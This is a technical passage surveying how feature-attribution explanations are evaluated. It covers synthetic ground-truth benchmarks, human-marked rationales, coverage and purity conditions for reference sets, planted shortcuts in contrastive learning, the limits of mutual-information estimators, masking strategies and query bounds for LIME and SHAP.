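TimeX++, one of the methods compared with TimePNS earlier, uses the information bottleneck to explain time-series classifiers. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which TimeX++ also searches for changes that would alter the prediction. Neither term of the bottleneck is practical to compute, so TimeX++ instead rewards keeping the same prediction and penalises masks whose probabilities stray from a preset value. A generator fills in the hidden parts with realistic values before the series is passed to the classifier.

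Zheng and colleagues compared the masks with planted regions in four synthetic datasets. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over all thresholds for turning the mask into a selection. The combined score summarises the trade-off between the two and has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Combined score | Best other method's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.891 | 0.832 |
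| SeqComb-UV | 0.907 | 0.406 | 0.847 | 0.712 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.878 | 0.391 | 0.759 | 0.688 |
| LowVar | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.947 | 0.869 |

TimeX++ had the best combined score every time, but its recall was low on the two SeqComb datasets. The masks may have missed values the classifier uses, or part of a planted pattern may be enough to recognise the class, in which case a sufficient explanation need not include the rest. The planted regions do not show which is the case, because they mark what determines the label, while TimeX++ explains the classifier's output.

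For real data without planted regions, Zheng and colleagues hid the 10% of values that each method rated highest and measured the classifier's performance. On a dataset of boiler faults, when they replaced the hidden values with averages, performance fell to 0.385 for TimeX++, 0.563 for its predecessor TimeX and 0.814 for values chosen at random. This tests whether the chosen values affect the classifier's performance, not whether they match a known answer.

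Other benchmarks are designed to make the model use the planted features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so relying on them does not help a classifier. The paper considers it reasonable to assume that the classifier's evidence matches the shape, but a classifier could still recognise a triangle from one corner.

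*XAI-Units* (2025) goes further and pairs each synthetic table of data with a handcrafted model that is perfectly accurate. The reason is the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many equally accurate models that reach their predictions in different ways. A trained model might solve the task without the intended features, whereas the designer of a handcrafted model knows what it computes. *ShapBPT* (2026) applies the same idea to photographs. Its ideal model returns the share of an object's pixels that are visible:

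v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

If 30 of an object's 100 pixels are visible, the output is 0.3 regardless of the background, so the object is the correct explanation by construction. But success on such a simple function may not carry over to a deep network, and the test cannot evaluate methods that need a network's internal layers.

Researchers can also get ground truth by intervening on a trained network's inputs. In FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images, they can remove a beak or a wing without leaving a visible gap. A part's importance is how much the network's output changes when that part is removed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report that nine widely used explanation methods showed significant limitations. However, like other tests that remove one part at a time, this approach can miss parts that can replace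 each other.

For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test by Bastings and colleagues. They insert words that give away the label, verify that the trained model relies on them, and then see whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top. Verifying that the model relies on the inserted words doesn't rule out that it uses other words as well.

### Words that people marked

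People can also mark the words in a text that justify its label. Researchers call these words *rationales*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that ERASER, a benchmark built from rationales, revealed a large gap between tests of the model's behaviour and tests of agreement with rationales. Explanation methods that do well on the first kind of test often fail to find the words that people marked. The method may be at fault, or the model may have used other words to reach its answer.

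Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether rationales that are more sufficient are also more useful to a model. They fine-tuned four language models on six datasets, including film reviews and hate speech, and measured

P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | marked words)

A value near zero means the model is about as confident with only the marked words as with the full text. A positive value means the other words raise its confidence, and a negative value means they lower it. For one film review, the model was more confident of the correct label when it saw only the marked words, "the greatest family-oriented".

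To measure usefulness, they trained the models to direct more attention to the marked words. This improved average performance on six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The BERT model improved most at recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, where its score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

If sufficiency indicated usefulness, the improvement should have been larger where the measure was closer to zero or negative. Across the datasets, BERT's correlation of −0.49 was in the expected direction but far from statistically significant, with only six data points. The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency also had no clear relationship to how well a model could learn to identify the marked words.

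For individual texts, the pattern sometimes reversed. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the 10% of texts with the highest values than on the 10% with the lowest. The corresponding difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. A value of 0.8 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, and a value of −0.8 only if that probability is at most 0.2. The model therefore classifies texts with very high values correctly, whatever the quality of the marked words. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects the influence of the surrounding text rather than the value of the rationale itself, and rename it *contextual impact*.

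People also disagree about which words to mark. In the hate speech dataset, several people marked each text, so Kamp and colleagues compared the words marked by at least one person with those marked by everyone. The larger set was more sufficient for all four models and usually more useful in training. A benchmark that accepts only unanimous markings would count the additional words as errors.

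## What the reference set must satisfy, and whether that can be checked

Someone who compares a photograph with photographs of dogs wants to know which part of it shows a dog. But a sufficient explanation keeps whatever the photograph shares with the references, whether or not this has to do with dogs, so it answers the question only if the shared content is the relevant content.

Let T be the relevant content, such as the kind of animal. Two conditions link it to the references:

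- **Coverage:** the references share all the relevant content with the input, so I(X;T|R) = 0. For someone who knows the references, the input adds nothing about T.
- **Purity:** the references share nothing else with the input, so I(X;R|T) = 0. For someone who knows T, the input adds nothing about the references.

These are the sufficiency and necessity conditions from the earlier theorem about graphs. So when both hold, the references and T have the same sufficient fixed subsets and the same minimal ones.

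### What each failure does to an explanation

In the four-bit photograph, X₁ marks the object, X₂ always equals X₁, X₃ is the background and X₄ is another detail. X₁, X₃ and X₄ are independent fair bits.

| Relevant content | What the references share | I(X;R), bits | A minimal sufficient subset | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | {1} | None |
| X₁ | X₁ and X₃ | 2 | {1, 3} | Includes the background |
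| X₁ AND X₄ | X₁ | 1 | {1} | Omits X₄ |
| X₁ | X₃ | 1 | {3} | Shows only the background |

In the second row, every reference has the same background as the input, so purity fails. The minimal subset has to include X₃ and carries 2 bits instead of 1.

In the third row, the relevant content is the output of a model that returns 1 only if X₁ and X₄ are both 1. The references share only X₁, so coverage fails. The output has 0.811 bits of entropy, and {1} keeps 0.311 of them. Seeing X₁ = 0 settles the output, but seeing X₁ = 1 leaves it a coin flip. (Purity fails here too, because the output does not determine X₁.)

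The first and last rows have the same mutual information, although one explanation is right and the other is useless. We therefore cannot tell from the amount of shared information whether it is the right information.

### How much relevant content can go missing

Research on learning from two views of the same thing usually assumes that coverage nearly holds. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, state this **multi-view assumption** as

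I(X;T|R) ≤ ε

where R is the second view, such as an altered copy of a photograph or the hidden words of a sentence. They consider the assumption mild for altered photographs, because a change of style leaves the content alone. It fails if heavy noise covers the object, or if too few words remain visible.

They prove that a sufficient representation then lacks at most ε bits of the relevant information. The same argument works for a feature subset. Rearranging the equation behind the theorem about graphs gives

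I(X_S;T) − I(X_S;T|R) = I(X_S;R) − I(X_S;R|T)

The same equation holds for the whole input X. If X_S is sufficient, I(X_S;R) equals I(X;R), while I(X_S;R|T) cannot exceed I(X;R|T). The right side is therefore at least as large for the subset as for the whole input, which gives

I(X_S;T) ≥ I(X;T) − I(X;T|R)

In the AND example, the bound is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, exactly what {1} keeps.

A second theorem by Tsai and colleagues shows that impurity leaves I(X;R|T) bits of irrelevant content in even the minimal sufficient representation. If the input determines T, a sufficient subset retains at least as many bits, and can retain more because it has to include whole features. In the example with the shared background, I(X;R|T) is 1 bit.

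*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* rejects the assumption that views share almost everything relevant. It proves that a minimal representation, which holds only shared content, lacks exactly I(X;T|R) bits of the relevant information. Other sufficient representations lack at most that much and may lack less. Minimality can therefore make predictions worse when coverage fails. In the AND example, {1, 4} is also sufficient for the references and predicts the output perfectly, but the definition selects {1} because it carries less information. The best prediction from {1} is wrong for 25% of inputs, and the paper's upper bound on this error is 29% in this example.

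The two papers disagree more about which T matters than about mathematics. An encoder must serve many later tasks, whereas the references for an explanation need to suit only one question. But choosing those references requires knowing what is relevant, which may be what the user hoped to learn. For example, someone who already knew that X₄ affects the output could choose references that share it.

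### Revised definitions

*Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning* describes an experiment that varied how much information two altered copies of a photograph shared. As the estimated amount of shared information grew, accuracy at classifying photographs rose and then fell. The paper conjectures that irrelevant shared content caused the fall.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, change the definition for this reason. Two views of a photograph may share its style and texture as well as its meaning, so they require a representation Z to keep only the part of the shared information that concerns the meaning, M:

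I(Z;V₂;M) = I(V₁;V₂;M)

The three-way term I(A;B;C) is I(A;B) − I(A;B|C), the part of the information shared by A and B that C accounts for. The minimal representation is then the one with the least information about the views beyond M.

If M is X₁ and the references share both X₁ and X₃, {1} satisfies the revised definition, so the explanation can omit the background. The revision does not fix coverage, because it requires only meaning that the views share. M is also as hidden as T. Pan and colleagues train without observing it. They give the two views different styles by mixing part of one image's frequency spectrum into another's, then train separate representations of meaning and variation. Their method did better than earlier ones on images in unfamiliar styles, but this does not show that it removed all the irrelevant content.

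Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, allow a representation to be only nearly sufficient. Their gap is the information about the second view that the representation loses, I(V₁;V₂) − I(Z;V₂). They bound the error on a later task by

c × (√gap + error caused by altering the input)

for some constant c. Reducing the gap from 0.04 to 0.01 halves its contribution to the bound. More data and a suitable network can reduce the gap, but they cannot reduce the other term, which depends on whether the alterations change the right answer. For a reference set, the corresponding error comes from references that differ from the input in relevant content.

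### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can violate purity deliberately and see what a model learns. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* does this with images and their captions:

1. Each image gets its own number, such as 101992.
2. The number appears as handwritten digits across the top of the image and as extra text at the end of each of its five captions.
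3. A model learns contrastively to match images with captions.
4. The test uses new images and captions, with or without numbers.

The score is the sum of six percentages, so its maximum is 600. Each percentage measures how often a correct match is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results when searching from images to captions or from captions to images. The table gives scores on tests without numbers. CLIP was already trained, while VSE++, a smaller model, was trained from scratch.

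| Dataset | Model | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and caption reconstruction | With numbers and feature disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | CLIP | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| Flickr30k | VSE++ | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| MS-COCO | CLIP | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| MS-COCO | VSE++ | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

When the test included numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ could match almost nothing, and CLIP did worse than before its extra training. The last two columns show two attempted remedies, one that also makes the model reconstruct the caption's meaning and one that disturbs whichever features the model currently relies on. Neither restored the original scores.

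Two controls support the explanation that the models relied on the shared numbers. Putting numbers on only the images or only the captions did not affect CLIP and lowered VSE++'s scores only slightly, so the digits were not simply covering up useful content. Giving every image the same number also had no effect on CLIP, as expected, because a constant carries no information.

The numbers violated purity but did not reduce coverage, because the images and captions still shared everything they had shared before. A sufficient representation would have kept both the numbers and the original content. The models kept mostly the numbers because contrastive training only requires them to find the right match in a batch, and picking one caption out of 128 takes just 7 bits. Impure references can therefore make a trained encoder lose relevant content, which is worse than the extra bit in the four-bit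 example.

The training loss may not reveal this. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves, for its model of the data, that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it ignores a given feature or distinguishes it. However, a loss that falls unusually fast may be a warning. In *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), the loss of the contrastive method SimCLR quickly dropped to zero when each photograph had its own watermark, but fell much more slowly without watermarks.

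The choice of reference affects what an encoder learns. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) adds handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits grew, contrastive encoders became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects, while the accuracy of a network trained on object labels barely changed. The two views of each photograph used in contrastive training shared the digits, but the object labels were unrelated to them.

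### Using a background dataset

A second dataset can show which variation is irrelevant. A biologist who wants a few genes that distinguish subtypes of cancer could measure gene activity in patients and in healthy people. Age and ancestry vary in both groups, but the subtype varies only among the patients. Weinberger, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting*, use such data in two steps:

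1. They train a network to compress and reconstruct the background data, here the healthy people. Its compressed summary, B, should capture the nuisance variation, N.
2. They keep this network fixed and select the features of the patient data that best reconstruct the whole input when combined with B. Since B already covers N, the selected features should capture the relevant variation, T.

Their theorem uses a small number ε to limit how far the data may depart from several assumptions. T and N must be nearly independent, and must remain so given either B or the selected features. Together they must nearly determine the input. The input and either factor must nearly determine the other factor. Then

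I(X_S;X|B) + I(B;X|T) − H(N) − 4ε ≤ I(X_S;T)

The right side is the quantity the biologist cares about, and it is hidden because nobody has recorded T. The left side guarantees a minimum for it, but the biologist cannot observe most of the left side either:

| Term | Meaning | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| I(X_S;X\|B) | What the selected features add to the summary | Yes, by estimation from the patient data |
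| I(B;X\|T) | What the summary records about inputs with the same T, averaged over all values of T | Only for the one value in the background data |
| H(N) | The total nuisance variation | No |
| ε | How far the assumptions are from holding exactly | No |

In the four-bit photograph, let T be X₁ and let N consist of X₃ and X₄, so H(N) is 2 bits and ε is zero. If the summary records both nuisance bits, selecting {1} gives a guarantee of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit, which is correct.

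Suppose instead that X₄ happens to be the same in all the background photographs, so the summary records only X₃. Then {1} and {4} each add 1 bit to the summary, and the method doesn't favor {1} over {4}. If it selects {4}, the guarantee is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and {4} carries no information about the object. But a user who overlooks X₄ would set H(N) to 1 bit and calculate a guarantee of 1 bit.

Weinberger and colleagues present the theorem as a reason for the two-step design, not as a way to calculate a guarantee. Since H(N) does not depend on the method, increasing the first two terms raises the bound even if the bound's value is unknown. They acknowledge that the assumptions may fail. For instance, if patients with one subtype are much older than other patients, the summary may contain information about the subtype, leaving less for the selected features to add.

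One test overlaid handwritten digits with pictures of grass twice as strong as the digits, and used separate grass pictures as the background data. The 20 pixels the new method selected clustered in the centre, where the digits were. Two methods trained to distinguish the two datasets chose pixels that covered only part of this area, because detecting that a digit is present takes less information than identifying it. A classifier also identified the digits more accurately from the new method's pixels than from theirs. Measuring that accuracy required digit labels, which a user of the method would not have.

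*Separating Common from Salient Patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues, 2024) builds similar assumptions into training. The network represents common and relevant variation separately. Training pushes the relevant representation of every background example towards the same constant, and the mutual information between the two representations towards zero. These constraints shape the network but don't test whether the data meet the assumptions. For example, if a disease is more common in older people, age and disease are dependent even if the network's two representations are independent.

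### Explanations that hold only on a sample

A set of examples can also be used to test whether an explanation is valid. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) study methods that accept an explanation if every matching example in a dataset has the same predicted class. The definition of an abductive explanation requires this of every possible matching input. Checking the dataset takes time proportional to its size, whereas checking all possible inputs is intractable in general.

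An explanation can be valid on a sample but fail on inputs the sample omits. Suppose the sample for the model that detects whether two shirts differ in colour contains only two photographs, one of two black shirts and one of a black shirt on the left and a white one on the right. On this sample, "the right shirt is black" is a valid explanation for "no difference". A third photograph, with a white shirt on the left and a black one on the right, would refute it.

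Amgoud and colleagues list ten desirable properties and prove which combinations are possible. Four of them cannot hold together:

- Each explanation is part of the input it explains.
- Every input in the sample has at least one explanation.
- No explanation contains a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
- Explanations of different classes never fit the same possible input.

Explanations without unnecessary features sometimes have to overlap, meaning that one input fits the explanations for two different labels. Suppose there are three photographs, one each of a dog, a cat and a bird, and the features record whether each animal is present. The label "dog" has two explanations without an unnecessary feature, "dog present" and "no cat, no bird", and the other labels have corresponding pairs. If "dog present" explains the first photograph, the other two explanations must include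 "no dog" to avoid overlapping with it. They are then "no dog, no bird" for the cat and "no dog, no cat" for the bird, and a photograph with no animals fits both. The same happens if we start with "cat present" or "bird present". If none of the three explanations includes a present animal, a photograph with no animals fits all of them.

The conflict also appears in a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. "Gives milk" explains why the antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why the crow is a bird. No animal in the dataset has both properties, but an input with both would fit two contradictory explanations. One way to prevent this is to accept only explanations that conflict with no valid explanation of another class. For the antelope, such an explanation needed 14 of the 16 features. Another way is to explain a simpler model that agrees with the original on the sample.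 This can give shorter explanations, but the two models may disagree on other inputs.

If a method returns *all* the explanations valid on a sample, enlarging the sample can remove explanations but never adds any, and explanations that hold for every possible input always survive. A sample can therefore refute an explanation, but it can confirm one only if it includes every possible input. If 1% of the inputs that match an explanation are exceptions, a random sample of 100 matching inputs will contain no exceptions 37% of the time.

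### Checks on a reference set

Tests of a reference set can also reveal a failure but cannot confirm that the set is adequate. The simplest test is to change the references. If two sets chosen for the same question lead to explanations with different information, at least one set fails coverage or purity. A difference in the selected features alone does not show a failure, because different features can contain the same information, as {1} and {2} do in the four-bit example. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced COCOA, reports that a single reference could work well and that results were similar for all corpora of 20 or more. This suggests that the results did not depend on a few unusual photographs. However, changing the references cannot reveal a flaw common to all the sets. For example, if most available dog photographs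 were taken on grass, a larger corpus only gives a more precise average of dogs on grass.

A user can test whether the method detects impurity by adding the same mark to the input and its references, and different marks to other inputs. A sufficient explanation must then include the shared mark. If the mark is missing, the method or the encoder has failed to detect shared content, so the lawn's absence from an earlier explanation is not evidence of purity. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found that CLIP gives very similar representations to images in which objects face different ways, so a comparison based on CLIP might miss a shared orientation. Passing the test shows only that the method can detect marks of this kind, and natural shared content may be harder to detect.

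Varying the backgrounds tests purity more directly. If the references share X₁ and X₃, replacing their backgrounds with random ones changes the minimal explanation from {1, 3} to {1}, which shows that the original set was impure. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) shows why it helps to break such a link. A small network trained to recognise shapes was right 89.4% of the time when each shape had its usual texture, but only 5.6% of the time when texture and shape conflicted. A network that first trained with random textures scored 87.7% and 81.2% on the same two tests. Tests with the usual textures alone would have shown almost no difference between the networks. But this check covers only the features someone thinks to vary, so it would miss a leash that appears in the input and in every reference. Replacing a background may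 also remove relevant content, such as the dog's shadow.

If adding a foil set removes the lawn from the explanation, as in the earlier example, then comparing with the corpus alone gave credit to a feature that is not specific to the corpus. Lin and colleagues measured the benefit of foils on X-rays of bones and joints. With integrated gradients, the average probability of the corpus's class as pixels appeared in order of importance was 0.807 with foils and 0.653 without them. But a poor foil set can mislead. If 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the foils are on grass, the lawn still gets credit. If the foils are all four-legged animals, the dog's legs may get none, even if they are relevant to the question.

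Checking the inputs and references alone cannot verify either condition, because both depend on T. Suppose the references share the dog and the lawn with the input. If the question is which animal the photograph shows, the lawn is irrelevant and purity fails. But the same photographs may satisfy purity if the question is what kind of scene it shows, because the lawn may then be relevant.

A user can record T for some inputs and then test purity among inputs with the same T. For example, if the backgrounds of dog photographs predict the backgrounds of their references, purity fails. If the user finds no such link, there may still be links that involve unrecorded features or are too weak to show up in the sample. A user who has recorded T for enough inputs could use T itself as the reference.

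## Whether sufficiency can be measured with data and masked inputs

Once a user has chosen a reference, checking an explanation means checking whether I(X_S;R) = I(X;R). The user can't read either side directly from a sample of inputs and references, because both depend on the probabilities of all possible inputs and references. If there are few possibilities, the user can estimate these probabilities by counting. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a worst-case formula for how many samples are enough. When the input has two binary features and the reference is one bit, about 490,000 samples are enough to determine the mutual information to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. With ten binary features, the formula gives about 195 million.

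Counting is impractical for photographs, so researchers usually train a network to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information. Comparing a lower bound for the region with one for the whole photograph does not show whether the region is sufficient, because the difference between them can be smaller or larger than the true shortfall. Suppose the photograph shares 8 bits with the references and the region shares 6, so the region lacks 2 bits. Lower bounds of 5 bits for each would make the region look sufficient, while bounds of 7 for the photograph and 3 for the region would suggest that it lacks 4 bits.

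To put an upper limit on the shortfall, we need an upper bound on the photograph's information about the reference and a lower bound on the region's. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) show in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that an upper bound is available when we know the probability of each reference given the input. We know this probability if the reference is the model's own output, but not if a person picks reference photographs by eye.

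### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE, the contrastive objective mentioned earlier, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It estimates mutual information through a matching task. Each input x comes with N candidate references, of which one, r, is its true partner and the others belong to other inputs. A network called a critic gives every candidate a positive score f(x,r_j), and the estimate is the average of

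log₂ [ f(x,r) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ f(x,rⱼ) ) ]

Taking the factor 1/N out of the fraction turns this into

log₂ N + log₂ [ f(x,r) / Σⱼ f(x,rⱼ) ]

The true partner's score is one of the positive terms in the sum, so the remaining fraction is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log₂ N, however good the critic is. With 1,024 candidates the limit is 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates. The limit does not matter when there is little information to measure, as in the physical systems that *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) analyses, which share at most a few bits.

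The estimate falls short even below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true value is I bits, InfoNCE gives at most

I − log₂ ( 1 + (2^I − 1)/N )

For a true value of 2 bits, the limit on the estimate is 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. Suppose a photograph shares 20 bits with its references and a region of it shares only 12. With 1,024 candidates, the limits are 10.00 and 9.68 bits, so if both estimates reached their limits, the 8-bit shortfall would appear as 0.32 bits.

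Ryu and colleagues trace the problem to the critic, which never learns how much more likely a pair is than it would be by chance. InfoNCE compares candidates only with one another, so multiplying all the scores for one input by the same number does not change the loss. They add an "anchor", an extra answer meaning that none of the candidates is the partner. This fixes the scale of the scores, and averaging their logarithms over true pairs then estimates the mutual information. The estimate is exact with unlimited data and a critic flexible enough to represent the true ratios, but with finite data it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

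### What no estimator can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no lower bound can avoid the ceiling if it has to be reliable for every possible distribution. Suppose a method computes a number from N pairs and, whatever the distribution, this number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, for any distribution and N of at least 50, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 *nats* (natural-log units, each equal to 1.44 bits) with probability at least 96%.

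In bits, the limit is about 2 log₂ N + 7.2, where N is the number of pairs. A million pairs can guarantee at most 47 bits, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion pairs.

The reason is a version of the birthday paradox. Suppose no reference appears twice in a sample of N. The references might have enormous entropy, but there might also be only 50N² equally likely references, since the chance of a repeat would then be only about 1%. In that case their entropy would be 2 log₂ N + 5.6 bits, and the mutual information could not be larger. A method that must not overstate the information in the second case has to produce a low estimate in the first, because the samples look the same.

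This rules out large guarantees, but not accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(R) and H(R|X) separately and subtracting. They estimate each entropy by training a model to predict the reference and measuring its average message length. They compared this method with others on 128 pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, using 128 samples per training step and tuning each method to get as close as possible to the known answer. The table converts their results to bits. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is another lower bound that a network can maximise.

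| True value | InfoNCE | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 89.4 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed log₂ 128 = 7 bits. The difference of entropies has no such ceiling, but each message length overstates its entropy by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too high or too low. The method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled articles, which should share almost no information. An error of that size would hide the loss of a feature that carries one or two bits.

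### Later estimators and their assumptions

Newer estimators give up the guarantee for every distribution and rely on assumptions about the data instead. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three families and found that each was best in some settings:

| Family | Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
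| Nearest-neighbour | Measures distances between neighbouring samples | Cheap and accurate in few dimensions | Impractical for raw images |
| Variational | Trains a network to tell true pairs from random ones | Copes with many dimensions | Understates large values |
| Generative | Learns the distributions themselves, for example with a diffusion model | Can reach large values | Needs many samples and depends on the shape of the data |

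The diffusion estimator recovered about 78% of the mutual information between correlated bell-curve variables with 64 dimensions each. It recovered only 39% after a one-to-one rescaling gave every variable a uniform distribution, although such a rescaling doesn't change the mutual information. This is a problem for measuring sufficiency because a region and a whole photograph have differently shaped distributions, and the estimator may miss more of the information in one than in the other.

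Compressing the data first can make estimates of shared information more accurate. Foresti and colleagues paired images of the same class, so that the two shared only their class. On raw images of digits sharing 3.3 bits, the estimators that finished were off by 0.6 to 2 bits. On small colour photographs that a trained network had reduced to 16 numbers, the best nearest-neighbour method was almost exact. This depended on the network preserving the class information. In a sufficiency test, a compressor that discarded shared content from the photograph but kept it in the region would hide a shortfall in the region's information.

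*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) presents a protocol for neural estimators that stops training before the estimate diverges. It reports nearly exact results up to about 10 bits, even with fewer samples than dimensions. The protocol explicitly assumes that a few hidden factors account for the dependence between the variables. If there are nearly as many factors as dimensions, it may be impossible to obtain enough data.

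### Filling in the hidden features

When the reference is a model's output, there seems to be a more direct test, which is to hide everything outside the region and run the model again. But a model with a fixed input size has to receive some value for every pixel. The definition of mutual information determines which values are right, because the probability of an output given the visible features is an average over the hidden ones:

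P(R|x_S) = Σ P(x_hidden|x_S) P(R|x_S, x_hidden)

The hidden values should therefore come from their distribution *given the visible ones*. A fixed fill, such as grey, assigns all the probability to one value. Values drawn independently of the visible part, for instance from another photograph, don't reflect what the visible part implies about the hidden part.

Suppose a picture has three patches, each dark (0) or bright (1). The first two show the same object and always match, and each is bright half the time. The third is independent of them and is bright 90% of the time. The model outputs 1 if patch 1 is bright and at least one of the other two is bright. The input is (1,1,1), and a subset of patches counts as sufficient if the output stays 1 with at least 90% probability.

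| Hidden patches | Nothing visible | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | Smallest sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
| Always bright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Empty |
| Drawn independently | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | {1} |
| Drawn given the visible patches | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | {1} and {2} |

On real pictures the two patches always match, so the output, which equals the first patch, also equals the second. {1} and {2} are therefore each sufficient in the information-theoretic sense, but only the method in the last row identifies both. {2} fails under independent draws because they produce pictures in which the two patches differ. As the discussion of necessity showed, such draws can help determine which of two matching features a model reads, but they don't test whether the subset keeps the information.

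Images that never occur cause a further problem, because training has not determined how a network should respond to them. A classifier shown a dog's head on a grey rectangle might answer "lampshade". The head would then look insufficient, even if every real photograph containing it gets the label "dog". Conversely, if the classifier answers "dog" for a plain grey image, the empty subset looks sufficient. Bassan and colleagues' work on self-explaining networks warns that searching for the smallest subset may make such errors worse, because the search tries many mixed inputs.

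Some language models have a natural fill for hidden words, because they learned to handle a special symbol for them in their original training. Other models can be trained on inputs with randomly hidden features, but Bassan and colleagues point out that this leaves open which features to hide and how many, and that hiding crucial ones may harm the model's performance. Their own networks learn which features to hide during training. Both kinds of training change the model, so neither helps someone who needs to explain a model already in use. That person can replace hidden values with samples from a generative model of the data, but errors in the generative model then become errors in the test.

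When masked inputs are filled with fixed values, checking whether a subset is sufficient takes only one run of the model. But Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is still NP-complete for neural networks.

### How many masked queries an explanation needs

LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate their sums of feature effects from the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this process as communication over a noisy line. The message is the list of relevant features, each masked input is one use of the line, and the model's output is what arrives. In their main case, a fixed fill replaces the hidden features and the output is

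Y = sum of the weights of the visible features + noise

Only k of the d features have non-zero weights. Identifying them means picking one of the C(d,k) possible subsets of size k, which takes log₂ C(d,k) bits, or roughly k log₂(d/k) if k is much smaller than d. If no single query can supply more than C_max bits, the number of queries T has to satisfy

T > (k/C_max) log₂(d/k)

For Gaussian weights and noise, a query supplies ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the variance of the visible weights' sum and σ² is the variance of the noise. Karakaya and Ercetin also prove that if an explanation needs more bits per query than the channel can carry, the probability of recovering exactly the right features tends to zero as the problem grows. This holds for any method, even one that chooses each mask based on earlier outputs.

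The main experiment uses d = 12 features, of which k = 2 are relevant, with weights of variance 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the relevant pair takes 6.04 bits. C_max is 3.8 bits per query, which gives a minimum of two queries. This bound is too optimistic because C_max counts information about the sizes of the weights as well as about which features have them. The query that supplies 3.8 bits leaves all 12 features unmasked, so its output reveals nothing about which two are relevant.

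Karakaya and Ercetin therefore also estimated by simulation how much information a given number of random queries supplies about the weights, and took the point where it reaches 6.04 bits as a benchmark. They compared three ways of finding the pair from the same outputs:

- Exhaustive search fits weights to each of the 66 pairs and keeps the pair with the smallest error. Its success rate rose sharply near the benchmark.
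- Lasso, a regression that favours few non-zero weights, stands in for LIME. It needed more queries.
- Ordinary least squares, which stands in for Kernel SHAP, fits all 12 weights and keeps the largest two. It needed the most queries, and it has no unique solution with fewer than 12.

Between the first two thresholds, the outputs contain enough information to find the pair, but Lasso often fails to find it. Exhaustive search can find it easily when there are only 66 pairs to compare, but finding 10 relevant features out of 1,000 would require comparing about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets.

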